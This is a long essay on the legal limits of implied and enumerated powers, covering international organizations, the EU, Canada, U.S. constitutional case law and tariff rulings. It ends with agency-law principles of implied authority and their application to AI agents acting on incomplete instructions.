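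The Court did find a limit in 1996, when a specialized agency, the World Health Organization, asked whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. The Court refused by eleven votes to three to answer, the first time it had turned down a request for an advisory opinion. It said that international organizations, unlike states, do not have general competence and have only the powers their members give them for a special purpose. The agency's constitution listed 22 functions. The Court accepted that the agency could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them, but reasoned that these effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful.

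The agency's supporters replied, with some force, that prevention was the only treatment, because the agency's own experts had concluded that no health service could cope with a nuclear war. But a duty to protect health by removing the causes of harm would extend to war, poverty, traffic and much else, and other parts of the UN already dealt with disarmament. The Court therefore used the agency's place in the larger UN system to limit its powers, since the supporters' reasoning had no obvious stopping point.

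The refusal made very little difference to the agency's supporters, because the General Assembly had put nearly the same question to the Court. The Assembly had broad enough powers to ask it, and the Court answered on the same day as the refusal. It advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake.

### The European Union

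The European Union began in 1958 as the European Economic Community, with six member states and a treaty mostly about trade. The Union may act only within the powers its members have given it by treaty. The Court of Justice enforces this limit, and member states and the Union's institutions can bring cases there.

The Court's leading decision on implied powers, *ERTA* (1971), concerned the working hours of truck drivers. In 1969 the Community had adopted common rules on driving and rest times. The next year the member states' ministers, meeting in the Council, agreed on how the states would negotiate an agreement on similar rules with other European countries. The Commission, the Community's executive, argued that only the Community could now make that agreement. The treaty expressly empowered the Community to regulate transport but mentioned agreements with outside countries only in a few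 other fields, such as trade.

The Court held that a power to make common rules within the Community can imply a power to make agreements with outside countries on the same subject. It went further than *McCulloch* had needed to by holding that once the Community has adopted common rules, its members lose the right to make agreements that would affect them. Otherwise, one member could promise Switzerland something that broke the rules it had accepted inside the Community. The Community's power to make agreements is therefore implied from the rules it has already adopted as well as from the treaty, so each new set of common rules can enlarge it.

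The Commission still lost the case, because the negotiations had begun years before the common rules and the Court thought a change of negotiator might have endangered the talks. But the Court had accepted the Commission's principle, so nobody had an immediate reason to defy the ruling. Later decisions both extended and restricted the doctrine. The member states wrote a version of it into the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, making the inferred power an enumerated one.

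The treaty also contains a clause for filling gaps, which the American Constitution lacks. Under what is now Article 352, the Council may adopt a measure needed to attain one of the Union's objectives even if the treaties do not supply the power, provided every member state's government agrees. This clause reaches further than the Necessary and Proper Clause, which requires a link to a listed power, because objectives are much broader than listed powers.

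The unanimity requirement did little to slow use of the clause while governments wanted the same things. A veto keeps a government from being outvoted, but it gives parliaments and voters no protection against a power that all the governments want. In 1972 the governments' leaders called for wide use of the clause, and in 1979 the Community relied on it to protect wild birds, which the common-market treaty did not mention. The member states added express environmental powers in 1987.

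In *Opinion 2/94* (1996), the Court limited how far the clause could reach. The Council had asked whether the Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. The Court answered that the clause "cannot serve as a basis for widening the scope of Community powers" beyond the Community treaty's general framework. Joining would bring the Community into a different institutional system, and the Court thought a change of such constitutional importance required a treaty amendment. Marshall's category of independent powers rests on the same idea, which the Court used here to block a specific plan. The member states responded in the Lisbon Treaty by directing the Union to join, but in 2014 the Court rejected the first draft terms.

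Four years after *Opinion 2/94*, the Court annulled a law for the first time for exceeding the power to harmonize national rules for the internal market. The law, a 1998 directive, banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty barred the Community from harmonizing national laws to protect health, so the directive relied on the market power. Germany, which the other members had outvoted, asked the Court to annul the directive.

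In its *Tobacco Advertising* judgment (2000), the Court held that the market power is not a general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely improve conditions for trade, and differences between national laws or theoretical obstacles to trade are not enough to justify it. Different rules on magazine advertising could well stop magazines from crossing borders. But the directive also banned tobacco advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays, and in cinemas, where a ban did nothing to help trade. The Court asked whether the law served the purpose of the market power, which is easier to judge than motive. It did not object that legislators also cared about health.

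The institutions followed the judgment closely when they tried again. A 2003 directive banned tobacco advertising in the press, on radio and online, and tobacco sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany challenged this directive too, and lost in 2006. The law professor Stephen Weatherill has described the Court's case law as a "drafting guide", because legislators can learn from it which wording the Court will accept. That is a fair criticism of many later cases, but the second directive was also narrower than the first, and it left advertising on posters and in cinemas to the member states.

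National courts claim a further power to check the Union. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that the German government needed a law passed by its own parliament before it could approve a measure under Article 352, which made Germany's veto harder to waive. In 2020 the court declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving the European Central Bank's bond purchases too readily. The bank supplied more reasons, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued.

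### Canada

Canada's constitution of 1867 lists the powers of the national Parliament and those of the provinces. The provinces' list includes "property and civil rights", which covers most everyday law. Anything on neither list belongs to Parliament, under its power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of the country. This is the reverse of the American arrangement. Canadian courts read this residual power narrowly for long periods, even though it could have supported national expansion, because the provinces' list gave the courts definite provincial powers to protect.

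Canadian courts also apply a more graduated rule for implied powers than American courts do. The further part of a valid federal law intrudes on provincial powers, the more closely it must be tied to the rest of that law. A provision that intrudes slightly needs only a functional connection, but one that intrudes seriously must be truly necessary. Hamilton suggested a similar sliding scale in 1791.

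Governments can ask Canadian courts for an opinion on a law without waiting for someone to break it, a procedure called a reference. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta used it to challenge a 2018 federal law that put a price on greenhouse gas emissions through a charge on fuel and a separate system for large industrial plants. The federal scheme applied only in provinces whose own pricing fell below a national minimum.

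In the 2021 carbon-pricing reference, six of the nine judges on Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law under the national-concern branch of the federal residual power. Chief Justice Richard Wagner defined the matter narrowly, as setting minimum national standards for the price of emissions. He found that the provinces could not deal with it themselves, because any province could refuse to take part and its emissions would harm the others. Emissions growth in Alberta and Saskatchewan had already partly offset Ontario's cuts. The Canadian test thus requires that the provinces be unable to solve the problem separately, while American defenders of the commerce power usually offer the same point about the states only as a justification.

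Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe dissented because they thought Parliament could describe almost any provincial subject as one of "minimum national standards". The majority answered that few subjects would meet all its conditions. In April 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government ended the consumer fuel charge that the Court had allowed, but it kept the pricing of industrial emissions.

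In 2023, two years after the carbon case, the same Court found most of another environmental law unconstitutional. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 let the federal government review major projects such as mines and highways, including ones that provinces would normally regulate. Alberta asked for a reference. Five of seven judges accepted that Parliament could assess a project's effects on federal subjects, such as fisheries, but they objected to the final stage, when officials had to decide whether the project was in the public interest. Officials could weigh the project's overall contribution to sustainability as well as its federal effects, so the government could review a mine because of minor damage to fish habitat and then refuse it for other reasons.

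The majority also thought the act defined federal effects too broadly. It counted any environmental change that crossed a provincial border, which included a project's greenhouse gases, though the carbon-pricing decision had approved only control over minimum prices. The two dissenters would have upheld the act and let courts correct individual decisions that exceeded federal power. That remedy would have been milder, but each developer would have had to sue after years of review.

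The two Canadian cases differ mainly in whether the federal purpose determined both when the law applied and what it did. The carbon law applied where provincial prices were too low and raised those prices, so the reason for federal action also set its extent. Under the assessment law, a federal effect triggered the review but did not determine its outcome. Parliament amended the assessment law in June 2024 to tie decisions more closely to significant harm within federal jurisdiction, but kept federal review of major projects. Alberta soon challenged the amended law as well.

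## Which limits have held

Congress has often rewritten a law after losing in court, as the Canadian Parliament did after its 2023 defeat, so a ruling against the government is weak evidence that a limit works. A limit has held in a fuller sense if courts have used it to strike down a law, if they have kept it since, and if the government did not soon reach the same end by another route. The table applies these three measures to the main internal limits on Congress.

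| Limit | Law it defeated | Is it still the law? | Time until Congress reached the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban that helps a tax only remotely is a police regulation | Ban on naphtha lamp oil, 1869 | Yes | Decades, if ever |
| A means must be "plainly adapted" | Paper money for old debts, 1870 | Yes, but the Court reversed this result in 1871 | 15 months |
| Manufacture is not commerce | Child labor law, 1918; coal wage rules, 1936 | No, the Court dropped it by 1941 | 20 years for child labor, 2 for coal wages |
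| A penalty is not a tax | Child labor tax, 1922 | Yes, though courts seldom apply it | 16 years |
| Courts do not add up noneconomic acts | School gun law, 1995 | Yes | 17 months |
| The same rule | Suits over gender-motivated violence, 2000 | Yes | Not yet |
| Congress may not force people into a market | None, since the insurance mandate survived as a tax in 2012 | Probably | The same day |
| A chain may have only one inferred power | None | No, the Court rejected it in 2010 | Does not apply |

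Only the lamp oil case and *Morrison* meet all three measures. Congress has renewed the Violence Against Women Act several times since 2000 without restoring the general right to sue. But the decision did not affect most of the act, including its grants to police, prosecutors and shelters.

A limit that eventually fails can still matter a great deal. A mill worker who was ten in 1918 was thirty by the time Congress passed a child labor law that survived in court. The delay was long because the Supreme Court blocked two routes, first the commerce power and then the taxing power. In most of the other cases, a route was already open.

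Presidents have fewer other powers to use when a court rules against them. Truman returned the steel mills to their owners after he lost *Youngstown*, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

### Other routes to the same end

An internal limit applies to one power at a time. If the commerce power does not support a law, Congress can try to justify it under the taxing power, attach it to a grant of money, or redraft it to look more like a regulation of commerce.

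Congress redrafted the school gun law in 1996. The new version covers a gun "that has moved in or that otherwise affects interstate or foreign commerce" (quoted in a footnote in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Squire*, 2026). Prosecutors therefore have to prove a link to commerce in each case, but this is easy because most guns have crossed a state line at some point.

The insurance mandate survived the limit on the commerce power without redrafting, because Roberts read the payment as a tax. An elected majority in Congress later removed the mandate's burden by voting in 2017 to reduce the payment to zero, starting in 2019.

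Congress has the most room to get around limits on its powers when it attaches conditions to federal grants. In 1984 it wanted every state to set a drinking age of 21, but it might not have had the power to set one itself, because the amendment that ended Prohibition gives the states special authority over alcohol. So it ordered the secretary of transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a lower age. South Dakota, which let nineteen-year-olds buy weak beer, sued.

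In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a condition tying federal highway money to a drinking age of 21. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who later wrote *Lopez*, held that Congress may use grants to pursue goals outside its listed powers. The spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, bear some relation to the purpose of the money, and not require the state to violate anyone's constitutional rights. The offer also must not be so large that it amounts to compulsion. Justice O'Connor objected that the drinking age had too little to do with building highways, since most drunk drivers are over 21. She would have allowed only conditions on how states spend the money.

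By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21. Congress used the same method for guns in schools. A 1994 law, separate from the one in *Lopez*, required states that took federal education money to have schools expel students for at least a year for bringing a gun, with exceptions for individual cases.

The Court first found a grant condition coercive in the insurance case of 2012. Congress had threatened to end all of a state's Medicaid funding, which pays for health care for poor people, if the state refused to cover more of them. Seven justices thought this went too far. South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget over the drinking age, while federal Medicaid money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The Court let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds. The program survived this limit, with forty states accepting the expansion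 by 2025, but the other ten had a real choice to refuse.

### A gun's earlier journey

The school gun law copied its link to commerce from an older provision, Section 922(g) of the federal criminal code, which bars several groups, including felons and users of illegal drugs, from possessing a gun "in or affecting commerce". In 1977 the Court held that nearly identical words in an earlier law required only that the gun had once crossed a state line. The Court was only interpreting the statute, but many lower courts have treated the decision as also settling whether Congress had the power to pass it.

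In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled unanimously in *United States v. Hemani* for Ali Hemani, a Texas man who kept a pistol at home and used marijuana a few times a week. The ruling rested on the Second Amendment, which protects a right to keep and bear arms. Justice Thomas joined it but added, in an opinion no other justice joined, that the law also appeared to exceed the commerce power, and he asked the courts to reconsider the issue. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the pistol came from a factory in either Austria or Georgia, so prosecutors could easily have shown that it had crossed a state line.

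Thomas argued that the ban does not control the movement of goods, because it applies long after the gun has arrived. He said it does not protect interstate trade either, because prosecutors need not show that possessing the gun threatens that trade. In his view, keeping a gun is also not an economic activity whose effects a court could add up under *Morrison*. He denied that *Raich* could save the law, because the law's purpose is public safety, not control of the gun market.

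Thomas's best argument is that proof that a gun once crossed a state line does not show that possessing it affects interstate commerce. *Lopez* had suggested that a required link could help if it ensured that effect case by case. Almost everything in a modern house has crossed a state line, and Thomas wrote that treating such a link as enough "could very well remove any limit on the commerce power". In a 2025 case, an appeals court upheld a North Carolina man's conviction for possessing a gun made in North Carolina, because someone else had taken it out of the state and brought it back.

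Thomas also noted that no one had won relief in the Supreme Court on a Commerce Clause challenge in 26 years. The next such challenge may come from the Fifth Circuit, which agreed on July 20, 2026, to have all its active judges rehear Curtis Squire's case. Reason's *How a street brawl led to a 5th Circuit case* (2026) recounts that police arrested Squire after a shooting in New Orleans. Prosecutors dropped the attempted murder charge after tests showed that the pistol in his home was not the gun used in the shooting. He still received more than four years in prison under Section 922(g) because of an earlier conviction for distributing heroin.

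Judge Stephen Higginson dissented from the decision to rehear the case. According to the Fifth Circuit opinion, he pointed out that every other federal appeals court to consider the law had upheld it, and asked whether the government would also lose its bans on possessing child pornography, explosives and biological weapons. These examples show how much law depends on weak links to commerce, but not that the links are adequate. The consequences might be milder than he feared, since Congress could still forbid felons to buy guns shipped from other states. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Fifth Circuit to Go En Banc to Review Constitutionality of 922(g)(1)* (2026) describes it as unlikely that the Supreme Court would soon adopt Thomas's view.

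The federal ban on machine guns does not even require a link. In *Temple Gun Club, Incorporated v. Blanche* (2026), the Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight on November 4 against sending a challenge to that ban straight to the full court. Judge Andrew Oldham argued in dissent that if links matter at all, the machine gun ban is the weaker of the two laws.

### Prohibitions that apply to every power

*Hemani* also illustrates why external limits are harder to avoid. Congress may be able to save a ban that exceeds the Commerce Clause by calling it a tax or adding a link to trade, but neither change would cure a Second Amendment violation.

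In the 26 years Thomas described, by contrast, the Court struck down federal laws under the First Amendment more than a dozen times, including laws on campaign spending, videos of animal cruelty and lies about military medals. The comparison is imperfect. Lawyers bring more free speech cases partly because they expect to win them, and a count of decisions leaves out laws that Congress never passed because it doubted its power. Still, a gap this wide suggests that someone challenging a federal law today should look for a right it violates before arguing that Congress lacked the power to pass it.

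Courts don't always enforce a prohibition written into the Constitution. In 1919 the Court unanimously let the government imprison people for circulating leaflets against the draft, despite the First Amendment. Courts can also stop enforcing external limits they once upheld. In 1923 the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia, where Congress has general authority, because it violated a right to make contracts that the justices had read into the Fifth Amendment. The Court abandoned that reading in 1937, around the time it stopped distinguishing manufacture from commerce.

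Congress also got around an amendment's limit in *Dole*, which concerned the drinking age. It could do so because the amendment protects a state's authority, which the state can choose not to use. A prohibition that protects individuals is harder to get around with funding, since a state cannot give up its residents' right to free speech in exchange for money.

### Orders to state officials

The Constitution does not expressly forbid Congress to give orders to state governments, but the Court has inferred such a rule and applied it fairly strictly since 1992. The first case concerned a 1985 law that required each state to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste produced within its borders. A state that failed to do so by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste if its producers asked, and would become liable for damages.

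In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down this last requirement by six votes to three. Justice O'Connor reasoned that Congress may regulate people directly but may not make a state regulate them for it, because state officials would then take the blame for a choice Congress had made. The dissenters replied that the states had negotiated the arrangement themselves, so it was strange to protect them from it. O'Connor answered that the division of power exists to benefit individuals, and state officials cannot waive it. The Court upheld the law's financial incentives and a rule that let states with disposal sites turn away waste from states without them.

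*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officers. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, admitted that no constitutional text addressed the question and relied on history, structure and earlier cases. He also rejected the claim that the Necessary and Proper Clause supported the duty, reasoning that a law that violates state sovereignty is not "proper." Justice Breyer, dissenting, observed that in Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, local governments carry out much of the central government's law, and that this may protect their independence better than a separate federal bureaucracy would.

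The federal background check system began operating in November 1998, seventeen months after *Printz*, so the decision changed who ran the checks but did not end them.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) had a larger effect. A 1992 law forbade most states to authorize betting on sports, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court ruled that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order one to pass a law. Congress has not banned sports betting directly, and more than thirty states now allow it. The decision meets all three measures, although Congress could still undo its practical effect by passing such a ban as an ordinary statute.

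This rule has lasted partly because it is fairly easy to apply. A judge asks whom the law addresses, which is usually simpler than asking how remote something is from commerce. Enforcing the rule also seldom forces the justices to block a popular national policy, because Congress can still pay states to cooperate or hire federal officers, at federal expense.

The marijuana laws suggest how much that limit can matter. *Raich* left Congress with full power to ban medical marijuana, but the federal government cannot order state police to help enforce the ban. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hemani* that forty states have legalized some use of the drug, and that the number of people sentenced for possessing marijuana under federal law fell sharply after the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2013 to hold back. The department's choice explains part of this decline, but it had a strong reason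 to make that choice because the federal government had to enforce the ban with its own officers. The states' refusal to help has achieved much of what Angel Raich sought in her failed challenge to Congress's power.

### Matching the remedy to the wrong

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deny people due process or equal protection, and Section 5 lets Congress "enforce" it. The word "enforce" is an internal limit like those in the table, because Congress has to show that its law enforces the amendment. But since 1997 the Court has required a closer fit between a law and its purpose here than *McCulloch* requires elsewhere.

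The change came from a dispute over a church in Boerne, Texas, that the Catholic archbishop of San Antonio wanted to enlarge. The city refused a permit because the building stood in a historic district. The archbishop relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which required a government to have a compelling reason for any substantial burden on religious practice, even one from a rule that applied to everyone. Congress had passed the act in response to a 1990 decision in which the Court read the constitutional protection of religion more narrowly.

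In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court held that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act could not bind the states. Justice Kennedy wrote that the power to enforce a right does not include the power to redefine it. A law passed under Section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment may go somewhat beyond the amendment to prevent violations, but there must be "congruence and proportionality" between the injury and the means. Congress had found hardly any recent cases in which officials used general rules to persecute a religion, yet the act applied to every law and official in the country.

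Under this test, the Court examines how closely a law fits the power behind it and looks for evidence of the wrong that Congress means to correct, whereas the lenient version of *McCulloch* requires only that the law be a rational means of using that power. The Court later used the stricter test to stop state employees from suing their employers for damages over age and disability discrimination under federal law. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), it used the test to protect North Carolina from a copyright suit over footage of a wreck identified as the pirate Blackbeard's ship. Other laws have survived the test. In 2003 the Court let state employees sue over family leave, because Congress had shown that states discriminated between men and women in granting it.

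Critics argue that "proportionality" lets judges substitute their own view of how serious a problem is for Congress's. Scalia, who had joined *Boerne*, abandoned the test in 2004, calling it "flabby". His complaint has some force, since the Court allowed suits over family leave but later refused them over sick leave for an employee's own illness. But a looser test would have let Congress expand its power by redefining the rights it enforces.

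By the third measure, *Boerne* has held only in part. In 2000 Congress restored some of the lost protection with a narrower law that covers religious groups in land-use disputes and prisoners in state institutions. That law relies partly on the commerce power and on conditions attached to federal grants. The 1993 act also still applies to the federal government.

### Clear-statement rules and the tariff decision

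Courts can also limit an implied power by refusing to find it in general words. Under a clear-statement rule, a legislature can grant a major power only by saying so plainly. In 1991 the Court used such a rule to keep a federal age discrimination law from overriding Missouri's retirement age for judges. In 2014 it refused to apply a chemical weapons statute to a woman who had spread irritants on a rival's doorknob, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant the statute to cover local assaults.

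A version called the major questions doctrine applies to powers that Congress gives to the executive. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat investigate, block, "regulate" or prohibit the "importation" of foreign property. It does not mention tariffs. Trump declared two emergencies, over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and at one point raised the rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

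On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president was relying on "two words separated by 16 others". The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its case depended on what "regulate" implied.

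The majority thought the power to "regulate" did not imply a power to tax. Many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name another statute in which "regulate" included taxation. When Congress has delegated power over tariffs, it has done so expressly and with limits. The act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

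The Court rejected the tariff defenders' argument that the president's power to prohibit imports entirely includes the seemingly milder power to tax them. It said a tariff differs in kind from an embargo because it raises money. Justice Brewer had used the defenders' reasoning in *Debs*, when he inferred a power to seek an injunction from a power to send soldiers. The Court's answer resembles Marshall's point about independent powers, applied to a statute instead of the Constitution, because it treats the power to take people's money as too important to be a detail of some other power.

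Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, a clear-statement rule. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result with ordinary methods of interpretation and thought the rule unnecessary. The decision is therefore better evidence that the Court will read a broad grant in context than that such a rule decides cases by itself.

The president soon found other ways to impose tariffs. He first imposed 10 percent tariffs under a 1974 trade law that allows them for only 150 days (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). In July, as that period ended, the government announced duties of 10 and 12.5 percent on most imports (Law360, *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*). On November 25 it announced further tariffs on China, the European Union, Taiwan and others over alleged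 overproduction (AP, 2026, *US to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others*). An economist quoted in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) expected the new round to raise the average rate from 12 percent back toward its pre-ruling level of more than 14 percent.

By the third measure, the decision seems to have failed within nine months. But the government had to refund importers, and the replacement powers come with conditions. Some expire unless Congress extends them. Others, under Section 301 of the 1974 law, require officials to find that a country has engaged in unfair trade practices. Before the decision, Trump could change a rate overnight, as he did when he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 84 to 125 percent. A clear-statement rule cannot do much more than this, because Congress can still grant the power and the president can still use any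 power Congress has already granted.

### Whether the list limits anything

Some scholars conclude from this record that the list of powers does little to limit Congress. Richard Primus, who distinguished internal from external limits, argues that Congress can pursue nearly any project with enough political support, provided it respects the Constitution's prohibitions. On his account, elections, the legislative process and individual rights restrain Congress, and the list was never needed for that purpose.

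David Schwartz goes further in *A Question Perpetually Arising* (2017), where he calls the belief that the Constitution's list of powers limits Congress "enumerationism" and considers it more an ideology than a rule of law. He contrasts it with "capable federalism", the idea that the national government can address every national problem. If enumerationism were the law, he reasons, Congress should be permanently unable to address several national problems, but he finds only temporary limits. The Court once put manufacturing, farming and labor relations beyond federal reach, then allowed Congress to regulate all of them without a constitutional amendment. He also points to federal powers over immigration, paper money and the taking of land, which he thinks the Court could not justify from the list.

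Schwartz also objects to the consequences a working limit would have. Franklin Roosevelt called the gap between what the states can do and what Congress may do a "No Man's Land of final futility", and child labor fell into that gap for most of the years between 1918 and 1938.

His history is mostly persuasive but too neat in places. He writes that slavery and race were the only issues on which an amendment granted national power to settle a dispute over what Congress could do. The Prohibition amendment of 1919 is hard to reconcile with that claim. In 1924 Congress also proposed an amendment to let it ban child labor, but too few states ratified it. People in those years evidently treated the Constitution's list of congressional powers as a real obstacle.

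Defenders of the list can also deny that judicial practice settles the matter. Gary Lawson compares Congress to an agent, and an agent can exceed his instructions even if nobody sues. Randy Barnett likewise assumes that a long line of decisions can be wrong when he asks the Court to overrule *Raich*. Ilya Somin has made the same argument about home distilling. In *Supreme Court Rules Government Cannot Bar Marijuana Users From Owning Guns*, Somin (2026) thought that all three concurring opinions in *Hemani* made good points, including Thomas's on the commerce power.

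This reply preserves a claim about what the Constitution means, but anyone who makes it concedes much of what Primus and Schwartz say about how the government works. Schwartz adds that once enough practices break a supposed rule, it is difficult to go on calling it law. Lawson himself found, in a study with two colleagues, that a stricter reading of "necessary" would not help the defenders much, so they would also have to narrow the listed powers themselves, above all the commerce power.

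A better argument for the list of Congress's powers is that it may limit Congress before a case reaches court. States still write most of the law on crime, families, schools and property, and members of Congress may leave these subjects alone partly because they believe they lack the power to regulate them. Primus can answer that they do so because voters prefer it. The two explanations usually predict the same behavior, but they differ when a majority in Congress wants a law and doubts its power to pass it. Since 1937, such a majority has usually found a power to cite.

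Schwartz does accept that federal laws must address national and not merely local problems. This limit might well produce the same result in *Lopez*, because Texas had already charged the student and more than forty states had their own laws on guns at schools. It would probably save the law in *Morrison*, since Congress had evidence of bias in state courts and 36 states asked the justices to uphold the law. The main difference from the Court's approach is that his limit would depend on whether the states could deal with the problem, instead of whether the conduct was economic. Schwartz leaves open how judges or legislators should decide which problems are national.

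## How agency law and AI developers define unstated authority

Lawson borrows his comparison of Congress to an agent from private law, where an agent acts for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Brokers, lawyers and auctioneers are agents, and their instructions seldom cover everything they have to do. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes the case law in the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Its rules do not bind American courts, but courts often consult them and give them considerable weight. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reprints many of these rules.

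### What an agent may reasonably infer

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act. Section 2.02, which appears in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when he acts. Lawyers call the authority to do what the principal directly ordered express authority, and the rest implied authority. Someone hired to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy gasoline at the principal's expense, even if nobody mentioned it.

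"Necessary or incidental" sounds like "necessary and proper", but section 2.01 also takes the principal's wishes into account. An act that serves the principal's goal is still unauthorized if the agent should know that the principal would not want it. The agent's sincere belief that he has authority is not enough. If he knows that the principal uses a word in a special sense, that sense governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in his position would read the instruction in context.

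Two court decisions from 2018 show how this works when an agent gives up someone's right to sue. In one, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to do so. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes the other, in which roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that the homeowners had to arbitrate, because the roofers' authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale.

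The difference is that the roofers accepted terms about the goods they had been hired to buy, while the lawyer signed something unrelated to taxes or estates. Still, few homeowners would expect to lose a right to sue because a roofer opened a package. A reasonable inference about the principal's wishes can therefore differ from what the principal would have said if asked.

A principal may revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when the agent should realize from changed circumstances that the principal would no longer consent. Congress's powers do not lapse this way, except where a court ties them to an emergency, as the Australian judges did with the defence power.

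### Loyalty and the cost of going too far

An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. He may not bill the principal for the full amount and keep the difference, even though the principal gets the widgets at the agreed price. The duty also affects how he reads his instructions, since under section 2.02 it is part of their context. He can't settle an ambiguity in his own favor, and the principal does not have to list every way of cheating.

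If an agent exceeds his authority, he may have to pay for the excess. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal wants a document delivered overnight for no more than $100 but names no carrier. An agent who pays $95 for a carrier he trusts has probably acted within his authority, even if a less reliable one charges $75. If he spends $150, he may owe the principal $50.

According to Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, an agent's unauthorized act binds the principal only if there was apparent authority, meaning the principal's own conduct led the outsider to think the agent had permission. Agency law therefore protects outsiders better than the old rule on company objects did. It also gives agents a personal reason to be careful, which members of Congress lack because they do not pay damages for passing an unconstitutional law.

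### Natelson's account of the founders

Legal scholar Robert Natelson argues that the founders took the idea of incidental powers from agency law. As part of his evidence, he notes in the Independence Institute's *Implied Powers in the Constitution* (2025) that lawyers among the founders, including Hamilton and Randolph, drafted or litigated documents that listed an agent's powers, such as wills and agreements with land stewards. At North Carolina's ratifying convention, James Iredell, a future Supreme Court justice, called the Constitution a "great power of attorney". Lawson, Miller and colleagues, including Natelson, defended the same view in a 2010 book, concluding that the Necessary and Proper Clause gave Congress powers incidental to its listed ones, which it had to use as a faithful agent would.

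Under Natelson's test, an incidental power can never be more important than the listed power it serves, and usually must be less important. It must also be either a customary way of carrying out the listed power or reasonably necessary to it. Writers of the time sometimes described a power as necessary if the listed power would suffer "great prejudice" without it. For example, a steward with authority to sell timber from landlocked ground could also sell the buyer a right of way, because the timber was useless without one.

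Marshall's "plainly adapted" test overlaps with the first part, since he agreed that Congress cannot infer a great and independent power. The second part is stricter than *McCulloch* as courts have usually read it, because a new and merely convenient measure would fail. Natelson denies that Marshall meant to go as far as that usual reading, and says that "convenient" had a narrower meaning in 1819. Marshall also left the degree of necessity to Congress, whose own powers were in dispute, whereas in agency law a court decides whether the agent's reading was reasonable.

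Natelson thinks the decisions upholding federal control of steelworkers, lumber wages and Filburn's wheat were wrong, because manufacturing and farming are too important to be incidental to trade. But his ranking of powers by importance is hard to apply. The power to imprison people seems graver than the power to run post offices, yet almost everyone accepts that Congress may imprison mail robbers.

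Natelson's history is open to challenge too. *The Agency Law Origins of the Necessary and Proper Clause* (Natelson 2004) argues that the opponents in the 1791 bank debate agreed on the clause's essential meaning and differed over how to apply it. This account fits Madison and Hamilton better than Jefferson, who rejected means that were only convenient. Mikhail (2019) examined powers of attorney that the founders used and set out the rival case that the Constitution is more like a corporate charter. Natelson counts royal charters among the documents that shaped the Constitution, so the two views partly overlap.

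Agency law also assumes that an agent can usually consult the principal. The American people can respond to Congress through elections, but they can change its powers only by amending the Constitution, which is slow. An AI system can often consult its user by sending a message.

### Applying implied authority to software

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a browser or an email account. It is not an agent in law. In an agency law textbook, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program cannot be one, even when it acts as an intermediary. A legal agent agrees to act for someone else and can be sued. If software spends $150 when the user authorized only $100, the loss falls on the user, the company that supplied the software or the seller.

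Riedl and Desai accept this and use agency law to guide AI design. They compare implied authority to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values when nobody can write down every constraint. They argue that lawyers and computer scientists both start from instructions that are bound to be incomplete. They cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An order for eggs might imply "at the best cost", but that is little help in deciding whether to pay an unusual price or go without a staple food during a bird flu outbreak.

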